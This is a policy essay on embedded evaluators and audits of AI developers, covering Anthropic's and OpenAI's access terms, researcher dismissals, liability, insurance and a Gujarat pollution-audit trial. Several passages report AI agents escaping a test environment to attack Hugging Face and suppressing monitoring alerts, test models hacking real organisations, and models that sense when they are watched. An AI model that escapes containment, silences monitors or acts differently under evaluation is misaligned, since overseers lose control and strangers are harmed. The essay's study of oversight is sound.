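### Reviews of the developers' own reports

METR gained inside access to Anthropic in stages, beginning with reviews of reports in which Anthropic assessed its own risks. The first report, from the summer of 2025, dealt with sabotage, meaning covert action by a model against the people using or developing it. Anthropic's evidence included capability test results, the behaviour of released models and trials with "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. METR had some measurements of its own, collected for other purposes, but its main task was to judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported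 the report's conclusion.

In March 2026 METR (2026) published its review of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. This time it examined the redactions as well as the argument. Anthropic gave METR the complete text, and METR judged the redactions against four criteria, including how much they covered. Readers still could not see the missing passages, but could learn whether an outside reviewer thought the redactions were reasonable. METR also reviewed a revised draft that Anthropic had not yet published, and committed to updating its opinion if the public version differed materially.

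In its May review, METR (2026) did not think that Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion about the danger that AI would take over much of the work of AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of people who used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, questions and framing, and said that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI research became fully automated. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its reviewers had seen a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the report, and had received answers to more than two dozen questions.

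This episode is modest evidence that an evaluator can criticise a developer and keep its access, because Anthropic gave METR much more access five months later. But it is only one case, and the criticism concerned the quality of an argument. Nobody has yet seen how a developer responds when an embedded evaluator's finding would delay a major release.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR also ran a month-long pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions about any of the four companies, except where noted in the report. Such a statement reveals nothing confidential, and without it readers cannot tell whether a redaction removed a trivial detail or the main evidence.

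A review of a developer's report is limited because the developer decides what the report covers. It also matters who requests the review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management that helps choose the company's directors, may request an outside review of the company's risk reports. It had not requested one of the August report when Mowshowitz discussed that report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. If the Trust had picked the reviewer, managers would have had less say over who judged their work.

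### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation went further because it concerned an event that OpenAI would have preferred had never happened. Two METR employees and one researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, examined OpenAI's internal records of the attack. They first had two days on site, and OpenAI then invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones. The three of them therefore had at most 18 person-days on site to study what about 1,200 agents had done.

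The investigators could not read so much material themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Their report acknowledged that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that the agents' output often lacked key details or was wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. He also said that the field lacks good ways to understand what a group of AI agents is doing and why. People can check an alarming passage that an agent flags, but they may never learn of one it overlooks.

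In July, METR, which takes no payment from developers, had set out the questions that a thorough outside investigation of such an incident should answer and the access it might require. The investigators called the August inquiry "brief", but it gave the public a source other than OpenAI on the size of the attack and the agents' conduct. Many researchers took it as a reason to seek more access of the same kind.

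METR and Redwood each had a researcher at OpenAI during much of the same period for a separate exercise, a test of the company's system for monitoring its agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers, whose company-issued devices never left the building. OpenAI received the full 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from the summary. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected safeguards in use, but the researchers had not checked the fixes.

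### A pledge and an accord

Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September treated embedded evaluators as part of a larger plan to slow the improvement of AI models. Outsiders would need to see inside the companies to know whether the companies were keeping to such a plan. Later that day, Sam Altman pledged "employee-like access".

Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord. In a statement quoted by ITPro, OpenAI describes its commitment as an agreement to "independent assessments of our safety controls". That is much less than the employee-level access Altman promised, since two outsiders could make such an assessment after a fortnight with selected documents. When OpenAI announced its programme in November, it cited the Accord but did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks it plausible that the programme satisfies the Accord, but says it does not meet Altman's commitment.

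In the weeks between, the companies and the evaluators negotiated over publication. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. The companies also worried that evaluators might take what they had learned to a rival. One person familiar with earlier dealings told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect may also bear on how risky its model is, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. For example, a new training method might make a model cheaper to train but its reasoning harder to monitor, and an evaluator could hardly explain that danger without describing the method.

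In its own proposal, published on 14 October, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, allow prompt publication of assessments, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its programme the next day. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. This solves the problem of evaluators not knowing that a relevant spreadsheet or list exists, as long as employees believe their managers really want them to share information.

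METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, which CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. CNA's later report says that METR cannot access these three kinds of information at all. That would be a heavier restriction, because an evaluator cannot judge the importance of material it never sees.

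METR is the only evaluator on these terms, which form the top tier of three planned tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive less information than METR but will have similar rights to publish. Those in the bottom tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish anything. SecureBio is in the bottom tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights afterwards. Under the current terms, the company could in principle block an unfavourable review of one of the gravest risks in the report.

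### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI negotiated separately with each of its four assessors, and the agreements differ a good deal.

Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their safeguards, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that anyone monitoring a model's reasoning would detect it. Apollo will see relevant code, training data and records of rewards, and can query intermediate versions of models. OpenAI decides which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names.

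Apollo may not publish something it learned from an employee unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer says her team ignored a warning about a model. If Apollo finds the warning and no response to it in the logs, it can report what happened. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to attest to her account. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule keeps gossip and honest mistakes out of the report. But if only a few people knew about the warning, OpenAI could work out from the request who spoke to Apollo.

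METR will assess misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for what it does. METR can sample versions of the model from different stages of the run, records of what the model did, and the output of OpenAI's monitors. Infobae reported that the scope of a second METR assessment, on monitoring, was still under discussion.

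Transluce will spend six weeks from early December examining the tests of deception and similar behaviour that OpenAI runs after training. Its staff will have access to a handful of models, at least one of them available only inside the company, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

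Transluce controls the text of its report, apart from redactions, but may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This keeps much of what embedding was supposed to reveal from the public. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, and Transluce can appeal to the committee over access or redactions. This is better than letting the executives whose work is under review make the final decision, because the committee is outside management, but it is still part of the OpenAI organisation.

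Goodfire will use its tools to analyse the inner workings of models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz compares this arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's help may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to oversight.

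| Part of independence | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose all four, and approves Transluce's individual staff |
| Pay | METR takes no payment | METR and Transluce take no payment; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices across the company | A defined task for each assessor, such as one training run or one set of tests |
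| Access | Roughly that of the company's risk-assessment staff, who are encouraged to talk | Agreed models, records and periods; Apollo interviews approved staff |
| Publication | No approval; narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly | Wider redactions; attestation for what employees tell Apollo; nothing from Transluce on internal-only models |

Anthropic's terms are clearly better on scope, access and publication, but no better in principle on selection, because the developer chooses the evaluators in both programmes.

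### What critics said, and how the companies replied

Von Arx said that OpenAI's four assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Without those messages, an assessor sees the formally recorded decisions but misses the arguments that preceded them and any doubts that people raised only among themselves. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI could dictate different terms to each assessor, with very different amounts of time and access.

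OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said that the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the key safety claims. This argument has some merit, because six people who study four precise claims for four months may learn more about those claims than six people who are free to look into anything. However, a narrow assessment can only test the claims that someone thought to write down, so it gives up the main advantage of being inside. OpenAI and Transluce have agreed on a broader assessment in early 2027, which would be a good opportunity for OpenAI to show that the first phase was only a start.

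The main complaint about Anthropic's programme was its size. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents, and he wants their number to grow as the models become more capable. Anthropic had compared the evaluators to the examiners regulators place in large banks, but Krell replied that banks get whole teams. Others were more enthusiastic, including John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, who called the programme exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

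Six people working full time would provide about 1,300 working days a year, compared with at most 18 on site in the Hugging Face investigation. That is enough time to pursue several questions properly but not to vouch for the whole company, so readers should not take METR's silence on a subject as reassurance. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture's Faculty and was in talks with others, including Hugging Face. It described these partnerships as early, with more limited access and publication rights.

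Experts also told Reuters they were concerned about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose the reviewers. Anthropic's promise not to veto METR's findings addresses only part of this concern. A developer that cannot block a report can still affect *d*, the chance of dismissal in the earlier calculation, by ending the arrangement after the report appears.

### A conclusion without its evidence

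METR had good access to Anthropic for its study of how fast the company is improving its models. The study began before the embedding programme and was separate from it. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It also concluded that AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

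Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR could publish its overall conclusions and tell readers that the redactions mattered, but it acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the evidence as a whole, which makes the redactions more serious because other experts might have read the same data differently.

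Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said that the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about. This is a reasonable argument against publishing the details, but a much weaker one against sharing them with a second evaluator or a government body under a duty of secrecy, either of whom could check METR's reasoning without making the details public. The FRONTIER Act would take this approach by letting a federal official read the unredacted reports.

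The October terms for METR's embedded team might have led to a fuller report. They limit redactions to narrow categories, and much of the evidence about what speeds up research is neither customer data nor legal advice. That would depend largely on how broadly Anthropic interpreted "model architecture".

Neither embedding programme has published much yet. METR's publications up to 5 November include reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, along with the study of its speed, but none that METR presents as the work of the six-person team. Apollo plans two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use and detection.

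### The dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator depends on employees who are willing to talk. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the inquiry into the attack.

In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any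 of its intellectual property. The researchers' joint letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to revoke it.

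OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It denied that the decisions were related to safety concerns or speaking out. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company told NPR that all three had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

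OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot settle who is right. It may have good legal reasons not to publish details about former employees. Both accounts may also be partly true. An employee could break a confidentiality rule while helping an investigation the company had invited, and managers who already found him troublesome might then enforce the rule more strictly than usual.

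The effect on other employees is easier to predict, because they also don't know which disclosures the company will treat as a breach of trust. An engineer who considers telling an assessor about an ignored warning now has to weigh the chance that her employer will see it that way. In the earlier calculation, the auditor had a reason to stay silent when dismissal was likely. The same reasoning applies to the people an auditor interviews, who have no other clients and may lose a very large income.

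Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its commitment to embedded auditors and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, and it signed agreements with four assessors the following month. Apollo's terms partly provide such a rule by listing approved interviewees. The list protects people who have permission to speak, but it offers little to someone who has noticed a problem and is afraid to ask for permission. METR's proposal for private interviews would have served that person better.

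### Describing access in common terms

Readers need a way to compare this many separate agreements. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a voluntary standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. It covers the evaluator's independence and access, and how openly the evaluator describes both. AEF-1 applies to outside evaluations in general, while the forum's open letter on embedding deals only with evaluators inside the company. Transluce will use AEF-1 in its final report to document the conditions it worked under. If every assessor did this, readers could easily see that OpenAI had approved one team's staff or had barred another from reporting on internal models. A disclosure standard cannot improve poor terms by itself, but it makes them harder to conceal by calling an evaluation independent.

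The access taxonomy by Charnock and colleagues, which they use to interpret the European code, is more precise about technical access. It distinguishes what an evaluator can do with the model, what information it receives about the model, and how long it has. Companies tend to conflate these, but an evaluator can have plenty of one and little of another. Transluce can read an internal model's unedited reasoning, which most outside testers could not do before 2026, but only for six weeks. Goodfire may come closest to the taxonomy's highest level of model access, since its whole task is to examine the model's inner workings, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

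Charnock and colleagues designed the taxonomy for tests of a model's dangerous capabilities, so it has no category for internal messages, private conversations with staff or records of how managers reached a decision. Most of the dispute over "employee-like access" concerns these kinds of information. A company could give an evaluator the highest level of access to a model and still prevent the evaluator from learning that the safety team had asked for another month.

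## The case against mandatory audits

The critics of OpenAI's terms wanted evaluators to see more, but other people oppose any legal requirement for outside checks. They argue that a mandate would shield the largest developers from competition, and that auditors would vouch for the safety of models before anyone knows how to measure it. Since the summer of 2026, they can also point to damage done by outside testing.

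### Protecting the incumbents

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, answered Amodei's essay within a week. "Stop pretending METR is independent when it is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff," he wrote, in a post quoted in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). He would see it as a bid for regulatory capture if the companies insisted on their own regulatory framework. The column adds that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit but a startup cannot. Its author, Erick Erickson, says Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all of it. The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* similarly says that the costs of mandatory audits "scale beautifully for incumbents and crush everyone else".

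The arithmetic behind this is correct. A $600,000 audit would take 1% of the revenue of a developer that earns $60 million a year, and 0.001% of the revenue of one that earns $60 billion. But the laws exempt nearly every developer the argument is meant to protect. Illinois requires audits only above $500 million in revenue. The FRONTIER Act would start at $50 million, but only for developers that have also spent $1 billion on AI in three years, and for them the same audit would add less than 0.2% to annual spending. The Patriot Post column names Meta as the competitor with the most to lose, but also reports that Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year.

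A better version of the argument concerns the supply of auditors. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by amuse on X, accepts that the FRONTIER Act spares small laboratories, but compares its system of licensed assessors to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months. If the established developers had standing contracts with the few competent auditors, a newcomer that crossed the threshold might have to wait. The wait would matter less for a yearly compliance audit, which looks back and so need not delay a launch, than under a law that required approval before each release, where every shortage of assessors would cause delays. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026), Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute argued that requiring government approval before release would add little security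 and do significant harm to competition.

Exemptions also don't change who writes the standards. The R Street Institute warns that industry may steer AI safety rules to its own advantage, as Stigler would have expected, and large developers have been close to the drafting. According to amuse on X, the Washington Examiner reported in September that OpenAI's lobbyists were backing regulatory provisions in the FRONTIER Act. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry self-regulator modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Sam Altman and Elon Musk praised the idea, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart's *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026). Even Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote California's verification law, has called on companies such as Anthropic and Google to create standards committees, according to Jefferson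 Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

None of this proves that the resulting standards will be bad for small firms. A company may support a rule because it thinks the rule is right. But a committee of large developers could easily settle on tests that need their own computing clusters to run, and a legislature could later lower the thresholds. The remedy would be to let developers give evidence to the people who write the standards, but not vote on the standards themselves.

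### Audits that reassure too much

Evaluators acknowledge that tests can prove little. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that results become less accurate when moving from single models to groups of agents. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, concedes that a lack of technical standards makes it hard to compare different assessors' results.

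A weak audit can be better than none, unless people trust it too much. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous and that an audit catches five of them. If customers use the remaining models just as they would have without an audit, the harm is halved. But if a clean report persuades customers to connect those models to twice as many of their systems, the five dangerous models that passed may do as much harm as all ten would have done. If the audit catches only two, the public is worse off than with no audit.

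Audits that check only a company's procedures can miss dangers in its products. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants, for more than a decade. In 2010 French inspectors found that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone that no regulator had approved. The certifier had announced its visits in advance, and its job was to review procedures, not test implants. An audit that only checks an AI developer against its own safety policy could fail in the same way.

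Supporters of audits can fairly reply that much of what an auditor checks needs no new science. An auditor can find out whether the developer ran the tests it promised and whether anyone read the alerts. PIP's purchasing records might have exposed the fraud without any laboratory work. At OpenAI, a competent outsider could have asked before July how quickly staff would notice if agents left their test environment. California alleges that, for weeks, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had left.

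The auditor can also state how confident it is, as the assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues require. A mandate should probably forbid developers to advertise an audit without stating its assurance level and what it excluded. The tests themselves also have some value. Mallen thinks there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current models do not game their tasks to pursue goals beyond the task at hand.

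### When the test does the damage

Each outside evaluator adds to the risk that secrets will leak. The Frontier Model Forum points out that repeating a developer's tests exactly may reveal sensitive techniques. If each evaluator had a 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, a developer with ten evaluators would face a nearly 10% chance of at least one. Having evaluators work on the developer's premises and devices lowers the risk but gives the developer more control over them.

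Irregular, an Israeli startup with about 45 employees, tests how well models can break into computer systems by telling them they are in a sealed environment and having them attack invented targets. In 2026 a wrong setting left some of these environments connected to the internet. A model from OpenAI then broke into a real website that had the same name as its fictional target, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* Models from Anthropic and Meta also reached real organisations. Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six of them, across three incidents, had compromised three organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, but with so many automated tests, rare failures will keep turning up.

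*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Irregular refused to say whether the fault had affected other clients. The company's 14 August account of the failure gave no total.

These incidents are a poor argument against mandates in particular, because the developers commissioned the tests themselves and no law required them. Keeping the work in-house would not have removed the danger either, since the much larger attack on Hugging Face began in OpenAI's own test environment. The incidents do show that a small contractor's mistake can harm strangers, and a mandate that led to more such tests without inspecting the testers would lead to more mistakes. Jeffrey Ladish, director of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the attack abilities of AI, said that companies like Irregular are necessary but that testers need better safeguards.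 An auditor who reads logs and interviews staff poses no such risk, so the danger is limited to hands-on testing, mostly of attack abilities.

### Disclosure and whistleblowers

John Bailey argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. California, New York and Illinois all have such laws, covering safety frameworks and incident reports. Publishing a safety framework costs far less than an audit and doesn't require the developer to let an outsider into the company. It also creates a promise that a court can later hold the developer to.

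The developers had no deadline for disclosing the Irregular incidents. Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about the same fault in late July. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they disclosed it separately over seven weeks, with Google last. A law can shorten such delays by setting a deadline. But a developer can report only what it has noticed, and OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of its agents in July until Hugging Face told it about the attack. Before then, OpenAI could have reported nothing and still complied with a disclosure law.

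Employees may know about a problem that managers have overlooked or want to keep quiet. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, forbids developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. That list does not include outside evaluators, so the law would be of limited use to someone in the position of Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. Regulators also cannot plan around whistleblowers, who come forward only if they have seen the problem, understood it and decided to risk their careers over it.

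### What California's lawsuit can do

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, which would be unfair competition under state law, and that its testing is a public nuisance. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

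California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows why sceptics of audits like liability. The state could compare what OpenAI had promised with what happened, without needing a new agency or an agreed science of measurement. It could also subpoena evidence, which METR cannot do. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are the company's own reports and not confirmed attacks, but they give the public some evidence of how often containment fails.

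The suit's limits are just as clear. It came four months after the attack, and a judgment may take years. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office still doesn't know the scope of the problem and has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. A judge can order OpenAI to produce more as the case proceeds, but the models in question will be old by then.

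The fines are small, at $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, about the estimated price of the most basic audit. The court might count differently, and the other remedies matter more. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If a court orders those safeguards, somebody will have to check that OpenAI complies, and that work will be much like an auditor's.

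A less obvious problem is that other developers may learn from the case to keep worse records. California's complaint uses OpenAI's own admissions against it. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), it also cites an October report in which OpenAI said that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A developer with worse records would have had fewer incidents to admit. Liability therefore gives a company a reason to be careful, but also a reason not to look too closely for problems, unless an outsider makes sure that the logs exist.

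### Liability and insurance

The economist Roland Fryer would let each developer choose between scrutiny and liability, according to aritang's summary, *WSJ Opinion*. A developer that is fully transparent to a certified auditor would face lighter rules, while one that keeps its secrets would have to pay the full social cost of any harm it causes. Safe developers should choose the auditor and risky ones should choose liability, because a risky developer that pretended to be safe would be ruined when the auditor found out.

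Fryer's alternative to compulsory audits works only if auditors catch enough hidden dangers that risky developers choose liability over an audit. Suppose a risky developer expects to cause $100 million of harm a year, an audit costs $1 million, and the penalty for hiding a danger is $1 billion. If the auditor catches half of hidden dangers, pretending to be safe has an expected cost of $501 million, so the developer chooses liability. If the auditor catches only one in twenty, that cost falls to $51 million, and the developer chooses the audit.

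Liability alone also does too little to deter the worst accidents, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $50 million a year, and it has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

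Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would close some of this gap with compulsory insurance. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026), he argues against relying on verifiers whom developers hire. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind both of the state's auditor laws, has acknowledged the same conflict of interest. Weil would have insurers assess the risk with their own capital at stake. An insurer that wrongly passes a model has to pay the claims, while an auditor that does so may lose some business years later. The insurer can also charge a careless developer more without proving to a court that anything has gone wrong.

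The sceptics also have reason to worry that mandates will weaken liability. The Dispatch reported that California's SB 813, as drafted in 2025, would have shielded developers who met a private body's standards from all tort claims arising from misuse of their systems. The signed act only lets a court consider the audit as evidence. Weil's plan would keep the threat of lawsuits, because without it insurers would have nothing to insure.

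Insurers have no long record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums, so they would still have to send people to examine models and logs and question staff, with much the same access as auditors. Insurance also covers losses only up to the policy limit, and a trillion-dollar accident would bankrupt most insurers too. If developers could choose among insurers, one that expected never to face such a claim could win their business by charging low premiums and asking few questions.

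## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

A developer that can choose its insurer may prefer one that asks few questions, and it can choose its auditor in the same way. Under the honesty condition set out earlier, an auditor has more reason to keep quiet when the client can dismiss it and take away its future profits. The best evidence on how often auditors give in to this pressure comes from factories in western India.

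### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, one of India's most industrial states, ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff were supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water, and report to the plant and the state regulator.

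The system had safeguards that would seem reasonable in an AI law. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify a firm that filed false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly, so some auditors presumably skipped some measurements.

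Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in a sample of 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For the audit years 2009 and 2010, they randomly assigned 233 plants to the new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one.

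At the 233 plants, the researchers assigned the auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. The researchers raised money for a central pool, which paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

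The researchers also had the colleges backcheck a sample of plants under the old arrangement. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants were over the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, while the colleges found that 59% were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the backcheck readings. A false reading in that range makes a plant appear to comply without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

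The new arrangement cut this false reporting by about 80%, but auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, while the backchecks found only 14% there. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant under the new arrangement than at one under the old, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest firms.

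Plants also polluted less once their auditors told the truth, though this effect is less certain than the effect on reporting. About six months after the last audits, emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old arrangement also account for part of the average fall, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings.

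Honest reports probably worked because the regulator used them. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off the electricity or water of about a tenth of the plants. A developer under a voluntary agreement faces no comparable penalty if its evaluator reports a problem.

### Four reforms at once

The trial cannot show that random assignment caused the improvement, because the plants received all the reforms together and the sample was too small to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of the reforms would work alone. If the plant still chose its auditor, an auditor known for leniency would still win business despite the backchecks. If the researchers had assigned auditors at random but kept the old fee, the auditors could not have afforded to take the samples.

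The evidence on the separate parts is weaker. When the accuracy bonus began at the start of the year, reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at plants under the new arrangement and stayed flat at the others. That timing suggests the bonus mattered, although something else could have changed at the same time.

The backchecks also seem to have had an effect on their own. Near the end of the trial, the colleges began visiting plants that still chose and paid their auditors, and auditors who had just had a client checked became more accurate at those plants. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative, but it is encouraging for legislatures that let developers hire their own auditors. Illinois could add backchecks without changing anything else in its law.

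Higher pay is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The new fee was 21,000 rupees above the old average, but doing an audit properly cost the auditor an estimated 26,000 rupees more than inventing the numbers. The typical auditor therefore earned less from an honest audit at the new fee than from a faked one at the old fee.

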